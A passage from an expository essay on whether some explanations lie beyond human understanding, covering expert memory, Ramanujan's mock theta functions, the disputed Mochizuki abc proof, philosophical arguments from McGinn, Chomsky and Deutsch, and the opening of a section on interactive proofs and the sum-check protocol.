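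Faloon was a keen runner, so he remembered 3-4-9-2 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for the mile. This gave him one thing to remember instead of four. He remembered other groups of digits as ages or dates, and later learned to arrange the groups into larger sets.

Early in the training, when the researchers gave him lists that he couldn't turn into running times, his span fell almost to where it had started. After months of practice with digits, he could repeat only about six letters. He never put more than about five digits in one group. He had learned many patterns that let him fit more digits into his short-term memory, which apparently hadn't grown.

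Notation helps in a similar way. In the ninth century, al-Khwarizmi wrote algebra problems in words, such as "a square and ten roots equal thirty-nine", which we write as x² + 10x = 39. Adding 25 to both sides gives (x + 5)² = 64, so x can be 3. A reader only has to follow one change at a time. Mathematicians also give a single name to something that takes a page to define, and once they know it well, they can think of it as one thing.

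Much of an expert's apparently greater mental capacity may therefore come from groups that other people could learn too. But Faloon needed over 200 hours to learn his, and they didn't help him remember letters.

Working memory still seems to set limits. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues asked academics and graduate students to interpret graphs in which several variables affected one another. For instance, a preference for fresh over frozen cake might depend on the flavour, and that effect might depend on the icing. Participants did worse with four variables than with three, and with five they were guessing, even though the graphs were in front of them. The researchers had chosen problems that are hard to split into parts. Someone who found a way to split them might do better, as Faloon did with digits.

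Practice doesn't remove all the differences either. Elizabeth Meinz and David Hambrick (2010) tested 57 pianists on playing music they had never seen. Practice accounted for about 45% of the variation in their scores, and working memory for about another 7%. The effect of working memory was small, but it was present even among pianists who had practised for thousands of hours.

People may differ less in learning that happens without deliberate thought. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* reports four experiments in which people gradually picked up a pattern of movements. Nobody was consistently better at this than anyone else, although the same participants differed reliably in working memory and mental speed. The task was very unlike algebra, but the result fits both Koedinger's data and Skycak's objection to them. People could gain from practice at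 similar rates and still differ a lot in how well they follow an explanation.

### Ramanujan's last letter

In 1913, Srinivasa Ramanujan, a largely self-taught mathematician working as a clerk in Madras, sent G. H. Hardy at Cambridge a long list of formulas. Hardy couldn't prove some of them, but thought they had to be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. Ramanujan spent five years in England and returned to India seriously ill. In January 1920, a few months before he died at 32, he wrote to Hardy about functions he had just discovered, which he called "mock" theta functions.

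An ordinary theta function is an endless sum such as

θ = 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + 2q¹⁶ + …

The powers are the square numbers, and q is between −1 and 1 or, more generally, a complex number of size less than 1. The sum has a symmetry that is hard to guess by looking at it. If we write q as e^(−πt), replacing t with 1/t multiplies the sum by √t. For example, the sum is about 1.0037 when t is 2 and about 1.4195, which is √2 times as large, when t is ½. Mathematicians call functions with symmetries like this modular forms. In *Uncovering Ramanujan's "Lost" Notebook* (2012), an oral history, the number theorist Ken Ono compares them to the sine and cosine of trigonometry.

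One of Ramanujan's new functions begins

f(q) = 1 + q/(1 + q)² + q⁴/((1 + q)²(1 + q²)²) + …

Close to q = −1, f becomes enormous. At q = −0.998, it is about −6 × 10⁹⁰. Ramanujan found a function of the theta type that almost exactly cancels it. Adding the two at that point leaves only about 3.99, and the total approaches 4 as q approaches −1. Near every other point where f becomes enormous, some theta function cancels it in the same way. But no single theta function works at all of these points, so f is not a theta function, although it behaves like one near each of them.

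Ramanujan gave 17 examples of mock theta functions. *Transformation of Third Order Mock Theta Functions and New q-Series Identities* (2025) notes that he sorted them by "order" without defining the word. Bruce Berndt, who has spent much of his career proving Ramanujan's formulas, says in the oral history that Ramanujan didn't give an exact definition of a mock theta function either. Sander Zwegers, whose 2002 doctoral thesis was *Mock Theta Functions*, calls the pages in which Ramanujan explains the idea "very obscure".

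Readers could check the formulas in Ramanujan's letter long before they understood what the functions were. In the 1930s, the English mathematician G. N. Watson proved most of the letter's statements and found three more functions of the same kind. He also showed that some of the functions are nearly symmetric when t is replaced with 1/t, with an integral left over. In 1987, the physicist Freeman Dyson said that mathematicians had yet to find the larger structure these functions belonged to.

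Zwegers found that each of Ramanujan's functions is part of a larger function with the full symmetry. The other part is an integral of an ordinary theta function, and leaving it out produces the kind of leftover that Watson had found. The completed function is not a simple sum of powers of q, which helps explain why people who studied those sums hadn't come across it.

Even then, experts needed time to see how much this explained. Berndt was on Zwegers's thesis committee and thought the work was great, but says he didn't realise what it would lead to. He also points out that Zwegers still had no definition of a mock theta function. Kathrin Bringmann and Ono supplied one using harmonic Maass forms, a wider family that includes the completed functions. They also used these forms to prove an exact formula for the coefficients of f that mathematicians had conjectured decades earlier. Mathematicians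 now understood Ramanujan's functions well enough to answer new questions about them.

Understanding Ramanujan may not take another Ramanujan. Zwegers was a doctoral student who could build on the work of Watson and many others. Hans Maass introduced the forms named after him only in 1949, so no reader in 1920 could have used them, however clever. Nobody could ask Ramanujan what he meant, but his idea survived because it was sound and readers could test it without him. Anyone with enough patience can put a number into both sides of one of his formulas and see whether they agree.

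Mathematicians understand the functions, but not how Ramanujan found them. Berndt says Ramanujan did not try to define them as harmonic Maass forms. In 2013, Ono, Michael Griffin and Larry Rolen proved that the functions fit Ramanujan's own description, including his claim that no single theta function cancels them everywhere. Ramanujan had made this claim without a proof, and nobody knows how he could tell it was true.

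### What Mochizuki says he proved

Unlike Ramanujan, Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, is alive and can answer questions. In August 2012, he released four papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. The conjecture is about whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with d, the product of all the primes that divide a, b or c, with each prime used only once. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so d is 330, far more than c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the only primes are 2 and 3, so d is 6, which is less than c.

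Cases like the second are unusual. The exact conjecture is that for every ε above zero, only finitely many such triples have c greater than d^(1+ε) (O'Neil, 2012, *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*). Roughly, two numbers built from many repeated primes rarely add up to a third such number. The conjecture is important because it connects addition with multiplication, and many other results about whole numbers would follow from it.

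Mochizuki had developed his method, inter-universal Teichmüller theory or IUT, largely alone over nearly 20 years. An interim report by Project LANA (2026), an international team trying to check the proof, explains part of the plan. The theory attaches a certain size, here called x, to a geometric object called an elliptic curve, and the conjecture follows if x can't be too large. Mochizuki tries to show that

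N·x ≤ x + C

where N is at least 2 and C is fairly small. Subtracting x from both sides and dividing by N − 1 gives x ≤ C/(N − 1). If N were 4 and C were 30, for example, x could be at most 10.

The hard part is showing that a quantity and N times that quantity are nearly equal. To do this, Mochizuki sets up two copies of ordinary arithmetic and links them so that the Nth power of a number in one copy corresponds to the number itself in the other. The link does not preserve all of the usual connection between addition and multiplication.

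LANA illustrates such a link with two simpler number systems. One is the whole numbers, including negative ones, and the other consists of expressions such as T + 1 and T² + 2, whose coefficients wrap around like the hours on a three-hour clock, so that 2 + 1 = 0. Both systems have infinitely many primes, so we can pair them off, matching 2 with T, 3 with T + 1, and so on. Then 6, which is 2 × 3, matches T × (T + 1), so multiplication carries over. Addition doesn't carry over, because 1 + 1 is 2 in the first system and 2 matches T, but 1 + 1 isn't T in the second system.

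Some facts that involve addition do carry over. If you add multiples of 4 to multiples of 6, you get exactly the multiples of 2. If you add multiples of their partners, T² and T × (T + 1), you get exactly the multiples of T. According to LANA, IUT is about what carries over in this way on a much larger scale, though the example leaves out too much of the theory to show whether the proof works.

### The step from 3.11 to 3.12

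For several years, most outside experts couldn't say what they would have to check. Mochizuki's papers are long and full of new terms, and they rely on much of his earlier work. In 2023, the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported that mathematicians feared the theory as one where you don't even know what you don't understand.

In March 2018, the German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded that the proof fails in the third paper, between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, where the crucial inequality is supposed to appear.

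A rough analogy is two countries that both call their money the dollar, where one country's dollar is worth N of the other's. A price of x in the first country is then N·x in the second, but this doesn't show whether x is large or small. You would get a limit on x only by forgetting the exchange rate. Scholze and Stix argued that once everything is converted consistently, Mochizuki's comparison gives no useful limit either. Mochizuki replied that they had treated objects as the same when the theory has to keep them apart, and so had simplified away the argument itself.

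*Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, a Kyoto journal whose chief editor was Mochizuki, accepted his papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. A blog post, *Latest on abc*, called it unheard of for a major journal to publish such an important proof while experts were publicly saying it was flawed. Ivan Fesenko, who supports the theory, responds in *About the Study of IUT and New IUT Prizes* that specially appointed editors made the decision, and that 90% of the world's experts in the relevant field are in Japan. His response addresses part of the concern about a conflict of interest, but not the objection to Corollary 3.12. Number theorist Kiran Kedlaya, who had spent years trying to verify the proof, said in 2020 that opinion among mathematicians had hardly changed since 2018.

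Some have since tried to repair or replace the argument. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) also objects to Mochizuki's papers, but claims that his own work fixes them and that his work and Mochizuki's together prove the conjecture. Mochizuki and Scholze have both rejected Joshi's approach, so it hasn't brought the two sides closer to agreement.

### An attempt at a formal proof

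LANA began preparing in 2023 and was announced in March 2026. Its goal is to write the disputed argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Its five core members include Hoshi, who took part in the 2018 talks alongside Mochizuki, and Kedlaya. One of its backers, the businessman Nobuo Kawakami, has separately offered a million dollars for a paper that finds an essential flaw in IUT.

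The team held several week-long meetings in 2025 and kept getting stuck between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, at what it called the "wall". At a meeting in San Diego in February 2026, it stated the problem more exactly. The theory has two ways of getting from one object to another, and allows some deliberate vagueness along the way. The proof needs both routes to lead to the same result despite this vagueness, and most of the team couldn't find a complete argument that they do.

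After the meeting, Adam Topaz, another core member, wrote an outline of the argument in Lean up to the point where the team was stuck. Mochizuki's group wrote code meant to carry the argument further, but this code contains "black boxes", statements assumed without proof. A program can confirm that a conclusion follows from such a statement, but not that the statement is true.

In July 2026, the ZEN Mathematics Center said in *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* that its project team was still suspending judgment. It said there might be a real gap, or the team might not understand the theory deeply enough. The German magazine Spektrum reports in *Eine neue Geometrie* that most of the field considers the abc conjecture unproved.

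### The readers, the author or the proof?

Mochizuki's supporters mostly blame the readers, saying that critics haven't learned the theory and bring habits from ordinary geometry that don't apply. This explanation was reasonable in 2013, when few people had read the papers closely, but it is less convincing now. Scholze won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, a few months after his visit to Kyoto. LANA had Hoshi's help and, by its own account, a few members who understand the theory well. It still got stuck at the step that Scholze and Stix had rejected, although it says its reasons differ from theirs in several respects.

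O'Neil thinks something counts as a proof only if its author can convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to work it out for themselves. Mochizuki turned down invitations to lecture abroad, which made it harder for outsiders to learn his theory. But he has taught it to colleagues, answered questions by video and written long commentaries. In a 2022 e-mail titled *Invitation to reopen dialogue concerning IUT*, he asked Stix to resume their discussion.

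Mochizuki's manner can't have helped, though. A section heading in his *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) compares professional training with "ChatGPT-type 'hallucinations'". His more recent *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) describes Lean as a "communication tool", and his group has exchanged code with Topaz, which suggests that he means it.

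Mochizuki's proof most likely has a gap. That would explain why capable readers who studied it separately got stuck at the same step, and why his many explanations haven't got them past it. But a correct proof would look much the same from outside if its readers lacked the concepts to follow it. Even a mathematician as capable as Watson proved many of Ramanujan's formulas without seeing the structure that explained them.

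But Watson didn't need that structure to know that the formulas were right. Mochizuki's readers have no equivalent test, because the abc conjecture covers infinitely many triples and no amount of calculation can confirm it. Another proof of the conjecture wouldn't show that his was correct either. They have to check the argument itself, and most of them can't find enough of it at Corollary 3.12 to do that.

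## Whether some explanations lie beyond every human mind

Several philosophers think some explanations may be beyond all human beings, however long people study and however good their teachers are. By contrast, although Mochizuki's readers can't tell whether his proof has a gap or they lack a concept, most would assume that if it is right, somebody could eventually explain it to them.

### Concepts a mind can't form

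In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a kind of mind cognitively closed to a theory if none of its ways of forming concepts could lead it to understand that theory. The same theory may be open to another kind of mind. Electrons are real, for instance, but a monkey presumably can't conceive of one.

McGinn also describes an imaginary mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. Such a mind could watch ice melt and wonder why, but it could never explain the melting in terms of molecules, because it can't think of anything it hasn't perceived. So a mind might recognise a problem and never be able to solve it.

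McGinn believes that people can't grasp the explanation of consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains why we have experiences, but argues that we can't find it in either of the places we could look. If we look inward, we find experiences, but nothing about how the brain produces them. If we study the brain, we find cells passing signals to one another, which seem the wrong sort of thing to produce a feeling.

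McGinn adds an argument about bats, which find their way by echoes. A full theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of sensing an echo, and to understand that explanation we would need a concept of the experience. But he thinks nobody can form the concept of an experience they have never had, just as a man born blind can't grasp what it is like to see red. The full theory therefore seems out of our reach.

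A theory of an experience may not need to convey what the experience is like. A scientist born blind can learn how the eye and brain distinguish red from green, and predict which people will confuse them. She doesn't know what red looks like, but she can answer many questions about seeing it.

McGinn himself mentions a precedent that should make us cautious. In the seventeenth century, John Locke concluded that people would never know what makes matter solid, because perception limits our ideas of matter. McGinn accepts that Locke now looks wrong about the physical world.

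### Rats and permanent nine-year-olds

The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, calls the existence of limits on human understanding a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that let us grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he sees no reason why minds should be different. He uses "problems" for questions that human minds are equipped to solve and "mysteries" for those beyond our abilities.

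Chomsky's usual example is a rat. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, he says you can train a rat to run quite complicated mazes, but never one whose rule is to turn right at every prime number. The rat might learn by heart to turn right at junctions 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, but it wouldn't know what to do at junction 13, because it doesn't have the concept of a prime number and no training will give it one. Chomsky thinks a differently built intelligence might find our mysteries as easy as we find this maze.

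A person who had never heard of prime numbers would also fail the maze, but could learn the rule in an afternoon, whereas teaching doesn't help the rat. We can't easily test whether teaching would help us with our own mysteries, because we have no teacher who knows the answers.

Jerry Fodor argued more broadly, without relying on biology, that every finite mind has some built-in structure that limits the thoughts it can have. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis disagree with him in *The end of science?* (2020), where they quote him dismissing the idea of a mind without such limits as "just incoherent".

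In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel considered people who never pass the mental age of nine. They could talk and learn a good deal about the world, but they could never understand Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. If they were the only people who existed, magnets would still obey Maxwell's equations, although nobody could conceive of those laws. If one of these people suggested that there might be truths none of them could ever grasp, he would be right, even though he couldn't give an example. Nagel thinks we are probably in the same position.

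Nagel was arguing against a view that *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* sums up roughly as follows: necessarily, if something exists, then somebody with mental abilities much like ours could conceive that it exists. His story is a good reason to reject this view, because what exists doesn't depend on who is around to think about it. But the story shows only that there could be truths beyond us. It doesn't rule out that an ordinary adult already has everything a mind needs to understand whatever we don't yet understand.

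### Did anyone ever understand gravity?

Chomsky thinks gravity is a real example of something humans can't understand. The chimpanzees in the tide story couldn't make sense of the moon pulling on the sea across empty space, and Newton had trouble with it too. He called action at a distance "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. Scientists of his time thought they understood a process only if they could picture it as a machine whose parts push on one another, and gravity didn't work like that. In Chomsky's account, later physicists got used to gravity without ever making it conceivable, and lowered their goal from understanding the world to understanding theories about it.

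Physicists can explain why the tides rise, answer new questions about them and work out what tides a planet with two moons would have, even if understanding gravity in the strictest sense would require a picture of parts pushing on parts, which people still don't have. Einstein also removed the instant action across a gap that troubled Newton. In general relativity, matter curves space and time, and changes in that curvature travel no faster than light. Human brains hardly changed in the more than two centuries between Newton's theory and Einstein's. Newton lacked mathematics and physics that other people had yet to work out.

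### What tools and other people add

Boudry and colleagues think people who argue that some mysteries are permanent confuse having a correct theory with finding it intuitive. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Nobody can picture one, but we can work out its properties from simpler shapes.

If you drag a point in a straight line, you get a line segment, which has two corners and one edge. Drag the segment sideways and you get a square, with four corners and four edges. Drag the square upwards and you get a cube, with eight corners and twelve edges. Each drag doubles the corners. It also doubles the edges and adds one for each old corner, since a moving corner traces a line. Dragging a cube in a fourth direction therefore gives 16 corners and 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges. A reader who has followed this can work out that the five-dimensional version has 32 corners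 and 80 edges, without being able to picture either shape.

McGinn's evidence is largely that consciousness bewilders us. Quantum phenomena bewilder physicists too, but physicists have an extremely accurate theory of them. Bewilderment can also fade. Boudry and colleagues report that experts in quantum mechanics often sense that a result is wrong before doing the calculation, and can estimate an answer by comparing a problem with more familiar ones, such as the behaviour of waves.

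They also ask whether the supposed limits apply to a brain on its own or to one with help. Our eyes can't detect X-rays, but X-ray film turns them into a picture we can see. Writing, mathematics, computers and colleagues extend our thinking in a similar way. If alien scientists had visited 40,000 years ago, they might have concluded that a brain that evolved among slow, medium-sized objects would never understand curved space-time. Humans have since come to understand it, though our biology has barely changed.

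Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with monkeys because we can ask how the brain produces experience, whereas a monkey can't understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer. McGinn's imaginary mind is a fair reply, since it can ask why ice melts and still never find out. Dennett also pointed out that anyone who clearly states a question they say we will never answer has given researchers something to work on.

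Boudry and colleagues conclude that if science does have a limit, each advance toward it will take more effort than the last, but no particular step will be impossible. They want anyone who claims that a mystery is permanent to show that no combination of tools, including future ones, could help solve it.

Nobody could prove that. But Boudry and colleagues can't prove that some combination of tools will always work either, and they accept that there may one day be theories nobody can grasp. Many of the aids they list help people use or check an idea more than understand it. People can use a computer model to predict the climate, for example, without being able to follow every calculation. Boudry and colleagues say that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, but that the scientific community does. A group can certainly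 answer more questions than any of its members, but if none of them can put the answers together, the explanation may still be beyond every individual human mind.

### Deutsch's argument step by step

David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks there is no such limit, because people are universal explainers. He argues for this in several places, including Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. His argument has roughly these steps:

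1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory.
2. The human brain is a universal computer.
3. So a human brain can carry out any computation that another mind can, apart from limits of speed and memory.
4. Technology can supply more speed and memory.
5. People can create explanations, and any mind that can do this can, in principle, create and understand every explanation.
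6. So nothing that can be explained is beyond human understanding.

The first step is standard computer science. A laptop can play games written for a 1980s console by imitating the console's chip one instruction at a time. This works because the laptop's own small set of basic operations is enough to imitate any other set. Deutsch goes further by claiming that a computer can imitate the behavior of any physical object, including a brain. In an essay that *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* discusses, he says this was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s.

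The second step is fairly safe too, since a person with a pencil can carry out a computer's basic operations one by one. Together, the first two steps answer Fodor. A laptop's built-in structure is fixed, but that doesn't mean some programs can run only on a different machine.

Chomsky replies to Deutsch that "infinite is of course not the same as limitless". English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them are in Greek. This raises a problem for the fifth step, because people might keep producing better explanations forever but never produce certain kinds. It doesn't affect the first step, because the same computer can print English or Greek.

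Deutsch considers a similar suggestion from the astronomer Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, Deutsch says that if Rees means we lack speed or memory, we can use computers, as we have long used pencil and paper. If Rees means anything else, Deutsch says, then Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch likens to believing in the supernatural.

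McGinn thinks consciousness has a natural explanation that a different kind of mind might understand, so his view doesn't appeal to the supernatural. In the same way, a monkey philosopher could suspect that something natural was beyond all monkeys, and would be right. Deutsch's charge that such views appeal to the supernatural works only if he has already shown that every mind capable of explaining anything can explain everything.

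### Things too big to remember

Strictly, a universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no brain has. Some objects won't fit into a given memory however cleverly we describe them. We can see why by counting strings of 0s and 1s. There are eight strings of three digits, but only six shorter ones: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. If each of these describes only one longer string, at least two of the eight have no shorter description. The same counting works at any length. Of all strings a million digits long, fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten digits shorter.

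In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram estimates that a human brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections. If each connection could store ten digits, the brain could hold 10¹⁵ digits. Almost no string of 10¹⁶ digits would fit, even when compressed as far as possible.

One of Deutsch's defenders in the online discussion replies that people can create more memory as needed. A better reply is that a string with no shorter description has no pattern, so it contains nothing to explain. A person can understand what a long random number is without memorising it.

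An explanation could also be very long, but it is hard to be sure that a long explanation has no short version. Logicians have an example based on a trick of Kurt Gödel's. It starts with a fixed set of rules for proving statements about whole numbers, and assumes that the rules never prove anything false. Logicians can then construct a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If it had a shorter proof, the rules would have proved something false. So it has no shorter proof, which means it is true. The rules can prove it by checking that no shorter string of symbols is a proof, but that proof would be too long to write down on Earth.

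The argument above for why the statement is true takes only a few lines because it uses an assumption about the rules that the rules themselves don't contain. New concepts often shorten explanations in this way, as algebraic notation did for al-Khwarizmi's equations. But nobody has shown that every long explanation has a version short enough for a person to understand.

Writing ideas down doesn't remove every limit of memory, because a person may have to hold several parts of an idea in mind at once to see how they fit together. The academics in Halford's study had the graphs in front of them and still had to guess when there were five variables. Deutsch would answer that we could enlarge the brain's memory, but his argument would then depend on technology that doesn't yet exist.

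### Thirty-two million years of reading

An explanation with 10¹⁵ steps would take about 32 million years to follow at one step a second. A computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in less than twelve days.

Deutsch knows that human lifetimes are short, but he argues that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. He said this in *David Deutsch*, an interview for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, when Patel asked why artificial minds wouldn't be fundamentally more intelligent than people. Patel doubted that speeding up human thinking would be easy. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay by one of Deutsch's supporters, likewise says that memory and speed "can always be added on".

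Even if it were easy, it might not help someone who wants to understand something now. One commenter in the online discussion accepts that he could come to understand anything if his brain were gradually improved, but says his future self couldn't necessarily come back and explain it to him. He compares this to telling himself at kindergarten age how an abstract branch of algebra applies to semiconductors. As a child he could have learned to move the symbols around, but without knowing why he was doing it.

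Deutsch applies the same generous standard to apes. He told Patel that an ape could probably run a fully human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons, though he thinks it would be highly immoral to try. By that standard, even a chimpanzee isn't closed to the theory of tides. The chimpanzees in the troop still can't understand it, and ordinary lessons won't help them. Deutsch's first four steps would still be true if a more capable mind were as far beyond people as Newton is beyond those chimpanzees.

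### Following a program without understanding it

According to the third step, a human brain can carry out the same computations as another mind, but the person doing so might not understand them. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose symbols to pass back. He gives perfect answers without understanding any of the Chinese.

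Deutsch likes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." The commenter with the kindergarten example replies that the understanding may then belong to the person and pencil together, and not to the person. Einstein could read his notes and reason further from them, but the man in Searle's room can't do that with his notes.

Combinators, a very simple system for rewriting symbols, can put a reader in something like the man's position on a small scale. K followed by two things keeps the first and drops the second, so Kab becomes a. S followed by three things rearranges them, so Sabc becomes ac(bc). The second rule turns SKKx into Kx(Kx), and the first turns that into x, so SKK leaves whatever follows it unchanged. You can easily check both steps and still have no sense of why anyone would write SKK. These two rules are enough to express any computation, but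 Wolfram says most people find combinators almost impenetrable, and he suspects they are fundamentally beyond any mind that works as ours does. That seems too strong, since people invented combinators and have proved theorems about them.

Another of Deutsch's defenders rejects this objection because Deutsch doesn't claim that running a program is the same as understanding it. He treats being a universal explainer as a further ability. The defender has read Deutsch correctly, but if understanding is more than computation, then the fact that brains can compute anything gives us no reason to think that they can understand everything.

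The argument then depends on the fifth step. Deutsch told Nautilus that any beings who can create new explanations are like us in the most important way. In his 2011 book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, he says he knows of no plausible argument that this ability has separate levels, so he "tentatively" assumes it doesn't. That is a reasonable guess, but he hasn't ruled out minds that can explain many things and not others.

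If people have always been universal explainers, it is also odd that they discovered so little for hundreds of thousands of years. Deutsch answers that early societies suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that hardly anyone could imagine improving anything. He infers this from the lack of progress and offers little direct evidence. Even if nobody had discouraged invention, small groups without writing would have lost many of their discoveries, as the Inuit of north-western Greenland lost the kayak.

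### Could anyone learn Terence Tao's theorems?

If every person is a universal explainer, every healthy person should be able to understand whatever the cleverest people understand. Patel challenged Deutsch on this by citing a survey. He said it showed that over a fifth of American adults couldn't do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence, and he asked whether these people could explain quantum computing.

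Deutsch says they could, if they wanted to enough and learned the culture that goes with it. He excludes people with serious brain damage, but thinks brain hardware can't be the problem for so large a share of the population. He compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to move abroad and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

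Patel replied that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that some of the difference is inborn. Deutsch suggested that identical twins might share some unmeasured trait that affects how parents treat them. That is possible, but he didn't say what the trait was. If he can blame every failure to learn on a lack of interest or an unknown cause, no failure could count against his view.

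People have had the same argument online about Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. One participant thought nearly everyone in the discussion could learn any concept that Tao understands, only more slowly. Someone whose sole purpose in life was to understand one of his theorems, with all their needs taken care of and experts to answer their questions at any time, would probably succeed.

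An opponent thought it was obvious that people like Tao understand things the vast majority can't. The opponent said that if there is a threshold above which a mind can understand everything, it would be a strange coincidence for it to lie exactly at Tao's level. But someone who believes in a threshold can put it much lower, so that most people are already above it and differ only in how long they take to understand things.

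Nobody has tested whether people could understand one of Tao's theorems after ten years of full-time help. Koedinger's finding that students gain from practice at similar rates is mildly encouraging, but it comes from small skills, not whole theorems. Many people could probably do it. It is less clear that everyone could, because a step may require holding more in mind at once than some people can manage. Even if everyone succeeded, that would show only that people are more alike than they seem. Tao is human too, so testing people on his theorems can't show whether some explanations are beyond all of us.

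### What a bigger brain might find

Wolfram asks what a brain like ours could do if it had many more neurons. To add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, you can multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result to get 5,050, instead of doing 99 additions. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no general shortcut like this, so every mind has to go through each step to find out what happens. A more capable mind might go through the steps faster, but it would have no short explanation to give us.

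In *Can something be literally impossible to understand?* (2025), James O'Brien, a computer scientist at Berkeley, appeals to a different general limit, Gödel's proof that any fixed set of formal rules leaves some truths out of reach. O'Brien takes this as a sign that some truths are beyond our intellectual tools. But Gödel's result also applies to the fixed rules of a more capable mind, so it doesn't show that such a mind could understand things we can't.

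Wolfram thinks a bigger brain would have an advantage because it could hold more concepts, which capture the regularities that exist even within irreducible processes. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words each, whereas today's artificial neural networks can easily contain millions of internal patterns that act somewhat like concepts, most of which have no name. A bigger brain could also keep more in working memory and build further on abstract ideas. Wolfram expects it could give us rough, simple versions of its thoughts. Without these, we might be like a dog that listens to a conversation about philosophy and catches only an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

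The comparison with the dog may be too pessimistic. Unlike a dog, a person who hears an unfamiliar word can ask what it means. Wolfram himself says that some ideas in his programming language baffled people at first but now take only education to understand. He suspects that reaching more abstract ideas takes both education and brain capacity.

Suppose a more capable mind had a million concepts that we lack, and we could learn any one of them. At ten a day, learning them all would take about 274 years, so nobody would live long enough to understand an explanation that needed all of them. Boudry and colleagues would call this a swamp rather than a wall, because each concept would be within our reach.

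### Evidence that would help to settle it

Past failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that people couldn't understand the solution. O'Brien describes a man who spent ten years trying to solve a rope puzzle. An expert saw the answer at once and showed him, and the man could then solve it easily. People have failed to explain consciousness for much longer, but they might still understand an explanation if someone showed them one.

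A better test needs a teacher who already has the explanation. The learners should be motivated and have years to study, with notes, good lessons and the chance to ask questions. For comparison, they should also study other material of the same length. If they mastered the other material but could never answer new questions about the explanation, whoever taught it, that would be good evidence of a real limit. If the time they needed grew only with the length of the material, Deutsch's claim that minds differ only in speed and memory would seem much more plausible.

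Even this evidence could not show that every idea is within human reach, no matter how many successes it included. One person who understands an idea shows only that this idea is not beyond all human minds. Failures are also hard to interpret, because they may not be permanent. Some of the older signers in Nicaragua went more than twenty years without understanding mistaken beliefs, and then learned to.

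Until recently, nobody could run such a test on the most capable people, because no teacher was clearly ahead of them. Chess now has one, and researchers have begun to test whether grandmasters can learn from it.

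## How a weak judge can check a stronger mind's claim

A grandmaster can test a chess program's advice by playing the move and seeing who wins. Many claims from a more capable mind can't be tested this way, and the person judging them may be unable to work out the answer herself. In 1985, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described an extreme version of this problem, which they called an interactive proof. A prover with unlimited computing power, who may lie, makes a claim to an honest verifier who can do only a modest amount of calculation. The verifier asks questions and decides from the answers whether to accept the claim.

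An interactive proof must be complete, which means an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It must also be sound, which means no prover, however clever, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

### A colour-blind man and two balls

Suppose a man who can't tell red from green has two balls that look identical to him. A friend says one is red and the other green. He holds one in each hand, shows them to her, and puts them behind his back. He then swaps them or leaves them as they are, depending on a coin he tossed in secret. He shows them again, and she says whether he swapped them.

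She will be right every time if the balls are different colours, but if they are identical she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, he can be almost certain that she can tell the balls apart, although he still sees no difference. This doesn't prove that the colours differ, because she could also tell the balls apart by a scratch on one of them.

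### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sum-check protocol, which dates from around 1990, lets a verifier check a total that would take her far too long to add up. A tiny example is enough to show how it works. It uses the formula

g(x, y) = x + 2xy

and does all its arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. For instance, 112 becomes 11. The prover claims that if x and y each take the values 0 and 1, the four results add up to 4. The results are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the claim is true, but suppose the verifier can't add them up herself.

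1. The prover adds up the results for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x as an unknown. That gives x + 3x, so it sends 4x. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 0 and 4, which add up to the claimed total.
2. She picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and puts it into 4x to get 28. The prover now has to show that g(7, 0) and g(7, 1) add up to 28.
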